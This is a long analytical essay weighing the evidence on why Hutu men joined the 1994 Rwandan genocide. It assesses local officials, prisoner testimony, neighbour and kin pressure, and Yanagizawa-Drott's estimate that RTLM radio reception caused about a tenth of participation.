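The most detailed example of a bourgmestre who could mobilize people for murder comes from Nyakizu, a commune on the border with Burundi. Human Rights Watch's *The Massacres* traces the rise of Ladislas Ntaganzwa, a medical assistant who was good at karate and generally popular. When the government legalized opposition parties in 1991, he became the local head of one, the MDR, and organized its young men into a youth wing.

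These young men practised *kubohoza*, or "liberation", which meant forcing members of the president's party to change sides. They went from house to house demanding party cards and hats, which they displayed on poles. They beat people who resisted, herded others to the market, and wrote reports on their visits. By mid-1992 Ntaganzwa was strong enough to turn on the bourgmestre, who fled the commune with his family after a crowd arrived with trucks full of machetes.

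A small group of electors voted on a successor in March 1993, and Ntaganzwa tied with a rival at 17 votes each. Before the second vote, his party threatened to "leave the commune" if he lost. In May the electors chose him unanimously. One later explained, "We elected MDR to save our lives."

As bourgmestre, Ntaganzwa dismissed employees who had not supported him and appointed a youth president in every sector. His friends included the school inspector, who handed out the teachers' salaries, and the youth director of a Baptist church, who also ran a camp for 13,000 refugees from Burundi. Ntaganzwa bypassed councillors he could not count on. In the sector of Rutobwe, where the councillor had a Tutsi wife, a party representative was actually in charge well before he became councillor in late April 1994. Residents repeatedly told researchers that Ntaganzwa's power had rested on fear.

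In April 1994 Ntaganzwa started the first killing campaign in Butare prefecture, against his prefect's wishes. Human Rights Watch describes ten days of massacres in which his men sent arriving Tutsi to the church at Cyahinda, cut off the route to Burundi and killed from seven in the morning until five in the afternoon. They then attacked Tutsi on the surrounding hilltops and used patrols and barriers to catch those who escaped. The National Police and later the army supplied firepower and tactical knowledge. The historian Michele Wagner also studied Nyakizu, and her 1998 article, "All the Bourgmestre's Men", emphasizes the importance of Ntaganzwa and his followers.

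Ntaganzwa had built most of this organization before RTLM went on air in July 1993. His young men already knew how to go from house to house, identify people on the opposing side and punish anyone who resisted. RTLM and the refugees, many of whom had fled Burundi's mainly Tutsi army, may have made it easier for him to direct the young men against Tutsi. But RTLM cannot explain how he acquired the means to mobilize people. Nyakizu was an extreme case, since most bourgmestres in Butare at first followed the prefect and protected Tutsi.

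According to Human Rights Watch, administrators in the Gikongoro communes of Musebeya, Kivu and Kinyamakara at first opposed the killing, with the support of residents who refused to kill. But their superiors in the prefecture did nothing to stop the violence, and national leaders wanted more of it. Local rivals saw a chance to gain power by joining the campaign, and took control from the administrators. Kivu and Kinyamakara were also the communes where soldiers or police ordered market crowds to attack.

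These cases support the view that local leadership mattered, since many people held back while their administrators did. They also show that an official could not prevent recruitment by refusing to help, because armed men and ambitious neighbours could recruit people without him. It is unclear how well people in these communes could hear RTLM, so their initial restraint is weak evidence of how they would have responded to its broadcasts.

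### Farmers who said the radio was for other people

When Mironko asked prisoners about RTLM, many began by saying they knew nothing about it. They said they had no radio or no batteries, or that they thought broadcasting was for people who had been to school. One asked him, "Do you think I even know what RTLM stands for?"

As the conversations went on, the prisoners turned out to know a good deal about what RTLM had broadcast. They recalled that it had named the Tutsi as the enemy and told farmers to keep a gun with them while they cultivated. A man in Butare said he had owned no radio and had not listened, then explained that RTLM used to tell people to "work", and that this meant killing Tutsi. He had heard it from others. Mironko thinks broadcasts spread through rural Rwanda by word of mouth, and that farmers discussed and reinterpreted what they heard. He concludes that the messages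 alone did not cause these men to kill.

He also distinguishes farmers from people in the towns, such as the young militiamen who listened to RTLM at Kigali's roadblocks. A survey of mainly rural prisoners could easily find little direct influence from radio even if many of the Kigali militia were acting on broadcasts every day.

For his book *Machete Season*, the French journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed ten friends from the hills around Nyamata, in Bugesera, who had killed together. They described gathering on a football pitch each morning, where leaders gave them instructions before they went into the marshes to hunt Tutsi. Men who stayed away had to pay a fine. Straus heard similar accounts, and the fines suggest that not everyone was eager to take part. However, the ten friends had spent years in the same prison, so their accounts are not independent, and researchers who think radio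 mattered have cited the same interviews.

### The minority who said radio incited them

Straus first used regressions, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another, to find out what distinguished the 15 per cent who said that radio had led them to take part. When he tested each factor separately, men who owned a radio, listened to RTLM or were younger were more likely to say that radio had incited them. When he put all three factors into one model, listening to RTLM and age remained statistically significant (meaning that chance alone was unlikely to have produced the association), but ownership did not.

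He found that these men had committed more violence than the other prisoners and were more likely to have led the killing. He then modeled the degree of violence using claimed incitement, listening to RTLM, owning a radio, and a combined measure of the man's motives, which ranged from intimidation through material gain to anger about the war. Only claimed incitement and motive remained significant. In a separate analysis, prisoners who owned radios and listened to RTLM tended to have more negative and racial views of Tutsi.

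This may be because RTLM made its listeners more hostile and therefore more violent, or because men who already disliked Tutsi chose RTLM since they agreed with it, and would have been among the worst killers anyway. Straus says he cannot tell which way the causation runs. It is also possible that men with more killings to account for had more need of an explanation and found one in the radio.

RTLM listening drops out of the last model, but this is weak evidence that listening was harmless. If the station made men violent by inciting them, listening will add little to a model that already includes incitement. A model without claimed incitement would be more informative about how listening related to violence. Also, only about 26 men said that radio had incited them, a small number for estimating several relationships at once.

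The association with leadership also suggests that the 85 per cent may be too high. Straus expected his sample to underrepresent the worst killers, because many of them had died, fled the country or refused to confess, and it included no one who had been a soldier on active duty in 1994. If the most violent men were also the most likely to have acted on broadcasts, radio probably incited more than 15 per cent of perpetrators. How many more is hard to say, but the sample would have to be missing a very large group of militiamen for radio to have been the usual route into the killing.

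Straus concludes that radio had real but marginal effects. In a later version of the analysis, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), he argues that RTLM set off certain attacks, particularly around the capital, spurred on some of the most important killers, and reinforced what recruiters told people in person. "Marginal" seems fair as a description of how many men said that radio moved them, but it may understate radio's effect on the genocide as a whole, since a few of those men were leaders who could bring others with them.

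### How far the prisoners can be believed

The most obvious objection to this testimony is that prisoners gain by blaming their superiors. A man who says an official ordered him to kill sounds less guilty than one who says he wanted to. Rwandan law offered shorter sentences to people who confessed and placed leaders in the most serious category, so defendants had good reason to describe themselves as followers. Many of the prisoners Mironko interviewed compared themselves to grass trampled when elephants fight, and he suspects that some were distancing themselves from the local notables who had led the killing.

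Straus's main reason for trusting the prisoners' accounts is that they had already been sentenced. This makes the accounts more credible, but a man who had told a court that he was only following orders would have had to contradict his own confession to tell Straus anything else. A better argument is that prisoners could also have blamed radio. RTLM's founders were obvious people to accuse, since they were on trial in Arusha at the time, but most prisoners did not blame radio. However, radio is a less attractive excuse, because a man who says that propaganda persuaded him also admits that he came to believe it, while one who says that officials and armed men made him take part can avoid discussing his opinion of Tutsi.

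Emilie Caspar, a researcher at Ghent University, interviewed former perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia, and many in both countries said they had simply followed orders. This could mean that obedience often leads people to take part in mass killing, but it could equally mean that perpetrators tend to give the same excuse afterward. Some interviewees also mentioned group pressure, fear for their own lives and hateful propaganda.

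Memory is another difficulty. Straus interviewed the prisoners eight years after the genocide, and they had had plenty of time to discuss the events with one another. He worked in 15 prisons, hoping to avoid relying on a version that had taken shape in just one. That is a reasonable precaution, although the same version could have become popular in all of them.

Straus also notes that prisoners had more reason to distort some answers than others. He regards their statements about motives, relations with Tutsi and their own crimes as the least reliable. Their answers about their ages and the size of their groups are more trustworthy, especially as he never asked them to name the other attackers. Their accounts of how they were recruited fall between the two. A man might exaggerate the pressure that a councillor put on him, but he had less reason to invent the visit, and documents from 1994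 confirm that officials were making such demands. The evidence that recruitment usually took place in person is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what the recruits were thinking.

Even an honest prisoner might not know what had influenced him. One of Mironko's interviewees in Ruhengeri, who had owned a small radio, insisted that merely hearing broadcasts "could not do anything" and that soldiers had forced people to kill. Yet he also said that RTLM reported what the soldiers were doing, and that people accepted the killing because the leadership supported it. Radio seems to have helped convince him that the soldiers had official backing. He did not count this as an influence, so he might well have answered "no" to Straus's question.

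Straus shares some of this doubt. When he pressed prisoners on how they could have killed neighbours they had known for years, they tended to give one of two replies. Some said the Tutsi was the enemy and that this was the law. Others said the devil had seized them, or that they had stopped thinking. Straus writes that he is not convinced people can always know what they are doing, and that something about repeated killing still does not make sense to him. He thinks he understands at least some of the conditions that led men to join an attack for the first time, but much less of what happened after that.

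The largest gap in Straus's study is the lack of a comparison group. To avoid harming people in Rwanda, his university restricted whom he could interview and did not allow him to study non-perpetrators systematically. Identifying them would have been difficult anyway, since a man who was free in 2002 might not have been caught yet. Straus instead compared the prisoners with census data, which showed that they were demographically ordinary. But he could not learn from the census whether non-perpetrators had listened to RTLM less often, or whether recruiters had come to their doors too. He also interviewed only men.

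Straus estimates that between 14 and 17 per cent of adult Hutu men took part in the violence, which matters as much for the case for face-to-face recruitment as for the case against radio. If recruiters went from house to house, they must have called on many men who never joined an attack. Some of those men may have hidden, paid a fine or gone on a patrol that hurt nobody. Straus acknowledges that he cannot explain from his data why one man became a perpetrator and another did not.

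## The case that war fear and pressure from neighbours drew people in

Orders and broadcasts do not obviously explain why some Hutu men joined attacks and most did not, because those who stayed out lived under the same government and could often hear the same stations. Some researchers have therefore looked more closely at what people feared and whom they lived among. In his study of four rural communities, the political scientist Omar McDoom argues that people did not kill simply because someone told them to. He also does not think they had always hated Tutsi and finally had the chance to act on it.

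### Fear of losing the war

McDoom did his fieldwork in 2002 and 2003 in two cells in Ruhengeri, a northern prefecture near the front, and two in Butare, in the south. He interviewed 42 residents and surveyed 296 people across the two prefectures. Unlike Straus, he questioned both prisoners and people who had not been accused of genocide crimes.

He concludes that mass mobilization depended on beliefs that many Hutu already held. They believed that Tutsi had oppressed them until the revolution of 1959, that Tutsi inside Rwanda were working with the RPF, and that an RPF victory would put the Hutu back under Tutsi rule. Someone who believed all this would see even an unarmed Tutsi neighbour as part of the advancing army. When the RPF resumed its advance after the president's death, the danger seemed immediate, and killing the neighbour could look like self-defence.

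A prisoner whom Straus interviewed, and whose testimony Luft (2015) reanalysed in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, described how this fear reached his area. He said there had been no problems before the president died. Then a businessman and the bourgmestre held a meeting and said that Tutsi were taking over the country and Hutu had to defend themselves. They told people to hunt the Tutsi who worked at the hospital and a Tutsi pastor. The prisoner, who had two Tutsi sisters-in-law, killed four people. Fear of the war was probably part of his motive, but an official had helped to create that fear and direct it at Tutsi.

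McDoom's communities do not fit very well with the idea that fear of the RPF was decisive, which would imply more killing where people had been closest to the war. In the northern cell, in Nkuli commune, Hutu had suspected their Tutsi neighbours for years and watched their movements closely. After 6 April attackers killed 53 of its 60 Tutsi within about two days. In Shyanda, the remote southern cell with the mixed patrols, the killing started more than two weeks after the president's death, yet only 11 of the 72 Tutsi survived. Long experience of the war may have made people readier to attack, but almost as large a share of Tutsi died in the community without it.

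National figures also raise doubt about the role of war fear. McDoom (2013), in *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, reports that 26.5 per cent of Hutu men were suspects in the average sector of Butare, which was far from the original front, compared with 19.5 per cent in the country as a whole. But the Tutsi share of Butare's population was about twice the national share, so more men may have taken part because there were more people to attack.

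Fear is also a poor explanation of who joined, because many men who stayed out must have had the same fear. McDoom himself treats the beliefs as a condition for mobilization, and thinks coercion, opportunism, conformity, racism and habit then drew in particular people. He later told Science News that he suspected participation depended partly on personal motives, such as wanting to defend the country or take a neighbour's possessions.

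Perpetrators had reason to exaggerate their fear afterwards, since self-defence is easier to admit to than theft. Even where the fear was real, radio could still have influenced people, because RTLM may have been one reason they were afraid. Warnings about the RPF were among the most common messages in Kimani's sample of the station's broadcasts.

### Joining with relatives and friends

Lee Ann Fujii, another political scientist, gives fear much less weight. In her 2009 book *Killing Neighbors*, she argues that neither fear nor ethnic hatred satisfactorily explains why people joined, and that their immediate social surroundings mattered more. Her research included interviews with 82 Rwandans in prisons and two rural communities. One community, in the north, had seen periodic fighting before the genocide, while the other, in the centre of the country, had seen no violence before 1994.

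According to Luft, Fujii found that local ties gave leaders opportunities to recruit, and that leaders used kinship to target male relatives. Once a man joined, the rest of the group pressured him to do what they were doing. He might also have Tutsi friends or in-laws, and which of these ties he acted on depended on the situation, especially on who was with him.

Fujii's clearest example is a man she calls Olivier, whom she describes as "every bit the willing executioner". He told her that if a member of his group spoke of saving someone, the others would order that member to kill the person. But one day, when he was alone, he came across a neighbour's boy trying to escape and pointed him towards a safe path. He explained that it was hard to save anyone "when you were in a big group".

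This is better evidence of group pressure than a prisoner's general statement that others made him kill. Olivier was alone in one case and with the group in the other, but his opinion of Tutsi and the broadcasts he had heard were presumably much the same in both. However, the story reflects well on him, and he might have helped the boy because he knew him. It is also better evidence of what kept a man in a group than of how the group first formed.

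Another of Fujii's interviewees, Fréderic, went on patrols that attacked Tutsi but said he had never killed anyone himself. He had quarrelled with Jude, the local organizer of the genocide. When Jude ordered him to join the president's party, Fréderic told Jude not to choose for him. Jude threatened him, and Fréderic paid 7,000 francs, about 35 dollars, to be left alone. Fréderic was wealthy, and a poorer man might not have been able to pay.

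### Mapping one sector house by house

Interviews can show how pressure worked on particular people, but not whether men with violent neighbours were generally more likely to take part. To find out, McDoom mapped Tare, a sector in Butare with 3,426 residents in 647 households. The gacaca process had produced a list of everyone who lived there in April 1994. In 2009 two research assistants visited and recorded where each person's home had been.

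McDoom defined a participant as anyone who had joined an attack group that killed at least one person. He analysed convicts and suspects separately, and counted someone as a suspect only if they were named on both the official list and a list drawn up by prisoners who had confessed. Of the 853 Hutu men aged 15 or over, 188 were suspects and 91 were convicts. He then drew circles of different sizes around each home and calculated the share of other residents in each one who had taken part.

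The table shows the results for the three smallest circles. The last two columns give the increase in a person's odds of participating (the chance of taking part divided by the chance of not taking part) for each percentage point increase in the share of neighbours who participated. These estimates adjust for age, sex, household size, population density and several other factors.

| Circle around the home | Convicts among neighbours of non-convicts | Convicts among neighbours of convicts | Increase in odds, convicts | Increase in odds, suspects |
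|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 3.3% | 6.2% | 4% | 3% |
| 200 metres | 3.6% | 6.8% | 20% | 11% |
| 300 metres | 3.7% | 3.9% | 2% (not significant) | 10% |

Participants also clustered within households. A person's odds of taking part rose by 21 to 25 per cent for each percentage-point increase in the share of other household members who took part. Being the head of a household multiplied the odds by about six or seven. Men aged 25 to 34 made up a large share of the convicts, so many killers had wives and children. This fits Straus's finding that recruiters expected each household to send men.

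Hutu who lived near more Tutsi were about as likely to take part in the genocide as those who lived near fewer, although McDoom had expected contact with Tutsi neighbours to restrain people.

McDoom also measured how far each person lived from the nearest "mobilizing agent", meaning anyone who had planned or led an attack. The average distance was 170 metres for convicts and 220 metres for everyone else. In his full models, this difference was significant only for suspects, and only when he used the 100-metre circles. He therefore considers the evidence for influence from above more tentative than that for influence from family and neighbours.

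How close people lived to an organizer is a weak test of what officials did. Almost everyone in Tare lived within a short walk of one, and a councillor could summon the whole sector to a meeting. Living 50 metres closer would hardly have made an order more effective. The measure also groups office-holders with anyone else who led an attack.

### Why participants might live close together

McDoom thinks social influence is the most likely explanation for the clusters, because people who live close together talk more often and can put more pressure on one another. He acknowledges that his data cannot prove this. At least three other explanations would account for similar clusters.

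Neighbours may have had the same recruiter. Tare's population density implies that a circle of 100 metres contained about 29 people, or five or six households, and a circle of 200 metres about 83 people, or 16 households. A *nyumbakumi* was responsible for ten households, a number between these two. If some *nyumbakumi* pressed their households to take part and others did not, participants would cluster at roughly the distances McDoom found, even if ordinary neighbours had no influence on each other. An armed group that visited some paths and not others would have the same effect.

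Participants who lived close together may also have listened to the same radio. Differences in reception are unlikely to explain clusters this small, because RTLM's signal would seldom have changed much over 200 metres. But relatives and neighbours could have gathered around one set, and McDoom's models do not include radio ownership or listening. If the owner of the set then urged his friends to join an attack, radio and neighbours would both have contributed.

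Finally, people who live close together tend to be alike. McDoom points out that Rwandans usually inherited their land, so killers are unlikely to have moved to be near other killers. But inheritance strengthens the objection that neighbours were alike, because fathers commonly gave their sons land nearby. Many neighbours were therefore relatives, who could have had the same quarrels, poverty or party loyalties. McDoom had no direct measure of wealth, so he used the distance to the sector's commercial centre and the height and slope of the land.

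He also argues that influence is more likely because the share of participants in a neighbourhood mattered, while population density did not. The density finding makes it less likely that clusters arose simply because more people lived there. But a shared recruiter would also raise the share of participants, so these findings do not help distinguish influence from recruitment.

McDoom's theory predicts that the effect on a person's odds weakens as the circles widen, and he writes that it does. For convicts, however, the effect is stronger at 200 metres than at 100. This is partly because a percentage point represents more people in a larger circle, but the pattern remains after converting the estimates to people. One more convict within 100 metres raised a person's odds by about 14 per cent, and one more within 200 metres raised them by about 25 per cent. A few isolated homes may have affected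 this pattern. For one convict, everyone else within 200 metres was also a convict.

The household result is less secure than it looks because it rests on very few cases. On average, other convicts made up 0.56 per cent of a convict's household and 0.06 per cent of a non-convict's. No convict lived in a household of more than nine people, so one fellow convict would have been at least an eighth of the other members. An average of 0.56 per cent across Tare's 94 convicts therefore means that at most about four of them lived with another convict.

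The figure for non-convicts is also puzzling, because the convicts' wives, children and other relatives should have raised it above 1 per cent. McDoom may have calculated the measure differently from how he describes it. The estimates for suspects are similar and are based on more people, but they could contain the same error.

The map cannot show who influenced whom, even if neighbours did influence one another, because McDoom knew where participants lived but not the order in which they joined. Two brothers who took part together might have persuaded each other, or a third man might have persuaded both.

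### Whom the killers knew

McDoom then compared the social networks of participants and non-participants in one community, a more direct way to study influence than measuring the distance between homes. Participants had much bigger networks, with more connections overall and more to other participants, according to *Social networks and close quarters*, a London School of Economics account of his research. Family ties and strong ties to other participants were the best predictors of who took part.

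These findings fit Fujii's account of leaders recruiting through relatives and count against the idea that the killers were mainly isolated young men with nothing to lose. But a man who knows more people will usually know more participants, even if none of them influenced him, and he is easier for a recruiter to find. Some ties may also have grown stronger because the men attacked together or later went to prison together.

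McDoom found that a small core of organizers did not fit the pattern, since their influence came from their personal characteristics rather than their position in the network. Pressure from relatives and friends may therefore better explain how participation spread than who started it.

### The same people killing, refusing and rescuing

Researchers who compare killers with non-killers place each man in one group for the whole genocide. Luft, a sociologist, thinks this hides a lot, because the same person could kill one day, refuse on another and save someone on a third. She analysed 31 published interviews with perpetrators and some of Fujii's material, and checked them against human rights reports and trial records.

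Several men killed some Tutsi to save others. One asked his councillor to spare his parents-in-law, and in return the councillor made him go at the front of an attack. Another said the authorities agreed to leave his group's friends alone if the group killed the other people on a list. Jean-Baptiste, one of the friends Hatzfeld interviewed, had a Tutsi wife. A crowd told him to strike a Tutsi man if he wanted her to live, and someone pushed him forward. These men still saw some Tutsi as individuals, so they cannot have been following a simple belief that every Tutsi had to die.

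Others paid to avoid the killing. In Hatzfeld's interviews, the usual fine was 2,000 francs, or about ten dollars. A neighbour would denounce a man who hid behind his house, and the leaders would set the fine. Because neighbours and leaders both played a part in punishing him, it is difficult to say which of them the man feared. Money could also save a victim. At a barrier, a militiaman recognized a Tutsi girl whom a soldier was about to shoot. He argued with the soldier and gave him 5,000 francs to leave.

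Luft also argues that killing changed the people who did it. Jean-Baptiste recoiled when he saw blood after his first blow, but he later said, "at first killing was obligatory; afterward we got used to it." Luft finds that these men came to dehumanize their victims largely through killing, whereas many scholars think perpetrators must dehumanize their victims before they can kill them. If she is right, extreme hatred in a prisoner who killed many people is weak evidence of why he joined. The same doubt applies to Straus's finding that RTLM listeners had more negative views of Tutsi, since those views may also have developed through killing.

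Her interviews are good evidence that behaviour could change, but not of how often it did. Twenty-one came from Straus's research and the other ten from Hatzfeld's group of friends, whose accounts are not independent. She also discarded statements that differed greatly from other testimony or from the reports. This may have removed false claims, but it could also have removed true accounts of unusual experiences, which matter in a study of how behaviour varied.

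Luft (2019) adds in *The Contribution of Social Movement Theory to Understanding Genocide* that the government's re-education programme probably affected how prisoners interpreted the violence, which is another difficulty with their testimony. Stories of saving someone need particular care because they make the teller look better. Accounts of killing one person to protect another are somewhat more credible because the teller also admits guilt.

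### What this view concedes to officials

None of these researchers thinks that fear and pressure from neighbours were enough without leaders. In his study of four communities, McDoom argues that mass mobilization also required the commitment of state institutions. That commitment gave people the signal to begin, made the attacks seem legitimate and assured the attackers that nobody would punish them. Even in Nkuli, where fear of the RPF was strong, the sector councillor led the attacks with help from soldiers, party extremists and villagers. In Tare, the first attack came the day after the interim president visited the commune.

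Luft gives officials a similar role in her comparison of Butare with Giti, a commune where most Tutsi survived. In Butare, people who had resisted saw the authorities kill moderates and Hutu who protected Tutsi, and many then joined the killing. In Giti, the bourgmestre travelled around to deter attacks, and nobody made an example of those who refused to kill. But the RPF captured the commune quickly, and the bourgmestre thought violence could have occurred if attackers had come from neighbouring areas, so it is unclear how long he could have prevented killings.

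In his 2021 book, *The Path to Genocide in Rwanda*, McDoom makes a similar concession about the national government. A review in E-International Relations quotes his conclusion that the killing became nationwide only after extremists had taken control of the centre. He still thinks some of the pressure came from below. He told LSE that violence had begun early even in places where local officials opposed it.

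That is good evidence that a local official's order was not always necessary. It is weaker evidence that ordinary residents wanted the killing, because soldiers, militiamen and the bourgmestre's local rivals could also start attacks against his wishes, as they did in parts of Gikongoro. To show that the pressure came from ordinary residents, researchers would need to know who led the first attacks in each place and whether anyone had sent them.

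## How much participation RTLM reception explains

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott concludes that RTLM caused about a tenth of all participation in the genocide. Interviews and maps of a single sector can show how men joined the killing, but not how many would have stayed at home without RTLM. To estimate that number for the whole country, he compared how many people the gacaca courts prosecuted in villages that could receive the station and in nearby villages that could not. Critics doubt that reception reliably shows who listened, and two later studies found no significant link between RTLM's coverage and the scale of the violence.

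### Hills between the transmitter and the village

RTLM had a main transmitter of 1,000 watts on Mount Muhe, a high mountain in the north-west, and another of 100 watts in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott obtained their specifications from the government's broadcasting agency and entered them into software that radio engineers use to predict how a signal travels over hills and valleys. The software estimated signal strength in every 90-by-90-metre square. From this he calculated the share of each village's area where a normal receiver could pick up RTLM.

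On average, RTLM's signal reached 18.5 per cent of a village's area. Danning (2018) reanalysed the data in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* and found that the signal reached only a tenth of the median village. About a fifth of the 1,065 villages had no reception, and only 104 had reception in at least half their area.

Simply comparing villages with good and bad reception would be misleading. The north-west was the political base of leading Hutu hardliners, and RTLM's founders may have put the main transmitter there because they expected a sympathetic audience. The north also had fewer Tutsi to attack, and the RPF advanced from that direction. Yanagizawa-Drott thought these regional differences were more likely to hide an effect of RTLM than to exaggerate it.

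He dealt with the problem by comparing villages only within the same commune. Two neighbouring villages could be at the same altitude and the same distance from the transmitter on Mount Muhe, yet one might have poor reception because a hill blocked the signal. A distant hill probably had nothing to do with whether the villagers were willing to kill. To isolate these accidental differences in reception, he adjusted for each village's latitude and longitude, distance from the nearest transmitter, average altitude and variation in altitude.

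If reception was a matter of chance, villages with good reception should have resembled their neighbours in other ways. He found no significant differences in population, population density, the direction of the slopes, or the distance to towns, roads and the border. But he had figures on ethnicity, schooling and wealth only for whole communes, so he could not check whether villages with better reception also had more Tutsi, and therefore more people to attack.

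The "villages" in Yanagizawa-Drott's study were actually sectors, as he says in a 2009 draft that gives their median area as 10.6 square kilometres. The numbers fit only sectors, since the country had 1,513 of these units and those in the study averaged 4,850 people, whereas a cell had about 1,200. Danning nevertheless describes them as cells, because the law established gacaca courts at that level. Yanagizawa-Drott lost almost a third of the sectors, mainly because he had to match records by name, and some had several spellings or shared a name with another in the same commune.

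### The regression and a worked example

The main calculation uses this equation:

log(h) = βr + X′π + γ + ε

- h is the number of people prosecuted for violence in a village. He added one to every village because 20 of them had no prosecutions, and zero has no logarithm.
- r is reception, from 0 (no signal) to 1 (a signal everywhere in the village).
- β is the effect of reception, which the regression estimates.
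- X stands for the village's other characteristics, such as its altitude and distance from the transmitter, and π for the weight of each one.
- γ is a separate constant for each commune, which absorbs whatever its villages had in common.
- ε is the part of the violence that nothing else in the equation explains.

Because h is in logarithms, β describes a proportional change. The estimate of β for all violence is between 0.48 and 0.53, depending on the controls, so a village with full reception had 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than one with none.

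Suppose that 350 people would have faced prosecution in a village without any reception. With β at 0.5 and reception at 22.5 per cent, one standard deviation (a measure of how much villages typically differed from the average), the calculation is:

350 × e^(0.5 × 0.225) ≈ 392 people

That is an increase of 12 per cent, in line with Yanagizawa-Drott's range of 12 to 13 per cent. With full reception the number would be 577, but this figure is mostly an extrapolation because so few villages came close to full reception. Neighbouring villages usually differed by less than 22.5 percentage points, since differences between communes account for 72 per cent of the variation in reception. The standard deviation within a commune was only about 12 points, enough to add some 21 people in this example.

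He also ran the regression separately for the two legal categories, which he labels militia violence and individual violence.

| Type of violence | Estimate of β | Increase at full reception | Increase per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 0.54–0.58 | 72–79% | 13–14% |
| Individual | 0.42–0.47 | 52–59% | 10–11% |
| All | 0.48–0.53 | 62–69% | 12–13% |

The margins of error are wide. With all the controls, the 95 per cent confidence interval for full reception runs from about 2 per cent more prosecutions to 157 per cent more. The result for individual violence is weaker, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference between the estimates for the two types of violence could easily be due to chance. Dropping the most violent 1 per cent of villages made little difference to these results, but it mattered more when the analysis used raw numbers instead of logarithms.

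Militia violence hardly rose with reception at low levels, then rose sharply once the signal covered much of a village. The 2009 draft offers a possible explanation. In its model, each Hutu villager decides whether to join an attack without knowing how worthwhile it will be. A broadcast calling for attacks makes him expect a greater benefit. It also makes him expect other listeners to join, which matters if a larger group is safer. Once enough people can hear the station, each one's willingness to attack reinforces the others'. (If attackers were competing for the same loot, a larger group would instead put people off.) The pattern in militia violence fits the theory, but Yanagizawa-Drott cautions that the estimates at each level of reception are imprecise, and individual violence does not follow the same pattern.

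### Violence in neighbouring villages

Men who heard RTLM could also have drawn in people who did not. To test this, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated the share of people with reception in other villages within 10 kilometres. An increase of one standard deviation, or 18 percentage points, in that share was associated with 48 per cent more prosecutions for militia violence. Reception between 10 and 20 kilometres away made no clear difference, and he found no clear spillover effect on individual violence.

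Reception in surrounding villages appears to have had a much larger effect than reception in the village itself, but about 20 times as many people lived in those villages, 96,600 on average. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that giving one more person nearby access to RTLM had about a fifth of the effect of doing the same for one more person in the village.

He suggests that the station won over some militia leaders, who then led attacks or recruited people beyond its reach. He quotes one of the killers Hatzfeld interviewed, who said that the enthusiasm of attackers arriving from neighbouring hills "was the toughest pressure the organization put on us." This supports the idea that outsiders drew people in, but it does not show that the outsiders had been listening to RTLM.

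Errors in the reception map could also produce the spillover. If the software misjudged a village's own signal, the signal in surrounding villages would help indicate the true one, and so would seem to matter even if it had no effect of its own. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of a plausible size would produce a coefficient of about 0.16. He found a coefficient of 2.04, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.53.

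A more serious weakness is that reception in the surrounding area varied little between villages in the same commune. A village's commune, its own reception and the controls for terrain and location together account for about 96 per cent of the variation in surrounding reception. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points, so the estimate compares villages whose surroundings differed only slightly. The increase of 48 per cent is for a difference more than four times as large. Yanagizawa-Drott relies on this estimate for most of the militia violence he attributes to RTLM.

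### Radio Rwanda and the deaths of children

Villages with better RTLM reception might have had more prosecutions because of radio in general, rather than RTLM's content. For example, the new government could have used Radio Rwanda after the genocide to encourage witnesses to come forward. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore repeated the analysis with Radio Rwanda's signal as a placebo, which should have no effect if RTLM's content was what mattered.

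With both stations in the regression, the coefficient was −0.004 for Radio Rwanda and 0.56 for RTLM. Reception of one station was also unrelated to reception of the other once he applied his controls. This is reasonably good evidence that access to radio after 1994 did not produce the result, if Radio Rwanda's transmitters stayed where they were, as he believes they did.

The comparison with Radio Rwanda is much weaker evidence about the content of the broadcasts. Radio Rwanda also carried incitement, such as the interim president's speech in Butare, so it was not a clean placebo. Its signal covered 86 per cent of the average village, which left few places without it for comparison. The estimate for Radio Rwanda is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.54, so its effect could have been as large as the one estimated for RTLM. Chance could also explain the difference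 between the two coefficients.

His other check uses a household survey instead of court records. The survey, from 1999 and 2000, asked women how many children they had borne and how many had died. Among about 2,400 households in 332 villages, he found higher mortality where RTLM's reception was better. The relationship held only for families who had lived in the village during the genocide, and mainly for sons, which makes sense because the attackers killed more males than females.

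The survey did not record when the children died or whether they were killed, and it could not include mothers who had died. These problems would not necessarily create a false link between deaths and reception, and differences in health alone are hard to reconcile with the results for sons and for residents in 1994. The findings therefore make it more likely that RTLM increased violence. But deaths could rise because the same number of attackers killed more people, so the survey is weaker evidence about how many people took part.

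### Schooling and the size of the Tutsi minority

Yanagizawa-Drott found that reception had less effect in communes where more Hutu heads of household had attended primary school. This may seem surprising, because schools had taught a version of Rwandan history that supported the government's view of Tutsi. He thinks educated people could compare RTLM with less extreme newspapers. But few newspapers reached the countryside, so schooling may instead have made people more sceptical, or communes with more schooling may have differed in some other way, such as wealth, which he adjusted for only by using the share of homes with a cement floor.

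He describes the effect of reception as about 50 per cent weaker where primary schooling was one standard deviation (6 percentage points) higher. But his coefficient implies a fall of about 0.5 in β, which is as large as the average effect of RTLM, so reception would have made almost no difference in these communes. This matches his 2009 draft, in which he found no effect among the third of villages with the highest literacy.

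RTLM's effect on individual violence was also weaker where Tutsi were a larger share of the population. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that ordinary people may have thought it riskier to attack a larger group. He found no such difference for militia violence, which makes sense if militiamen had better weapons and attacked in groups.

### From villages to the whole country

To estimate RTLM's total effect, Yanagizawa-Drott used the regressions to predict how many prosecutions there would have been if no village had received RTLM. He repeated this 500 times, varying the coefficients within their margins of error, and scaled the results up to include the missing villages.

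| Type of violence | Actual prosecutions | Estimate without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, counting spillovers | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Militia, direct effect only | 77,269 | 71,311 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Individual | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| All, counting spillovers | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

The estimate of 51,000 people is imprecise. The standard deviation across the 500 repetitions was about 21,000, which gives a rough 95 per cent range of 9,000 to 93,000, or 2 to 18 per cent of participation. The data are therefore compatible with a very small effect, but within this model they are much harder to reconcile with RTLM being responsible for most participation.

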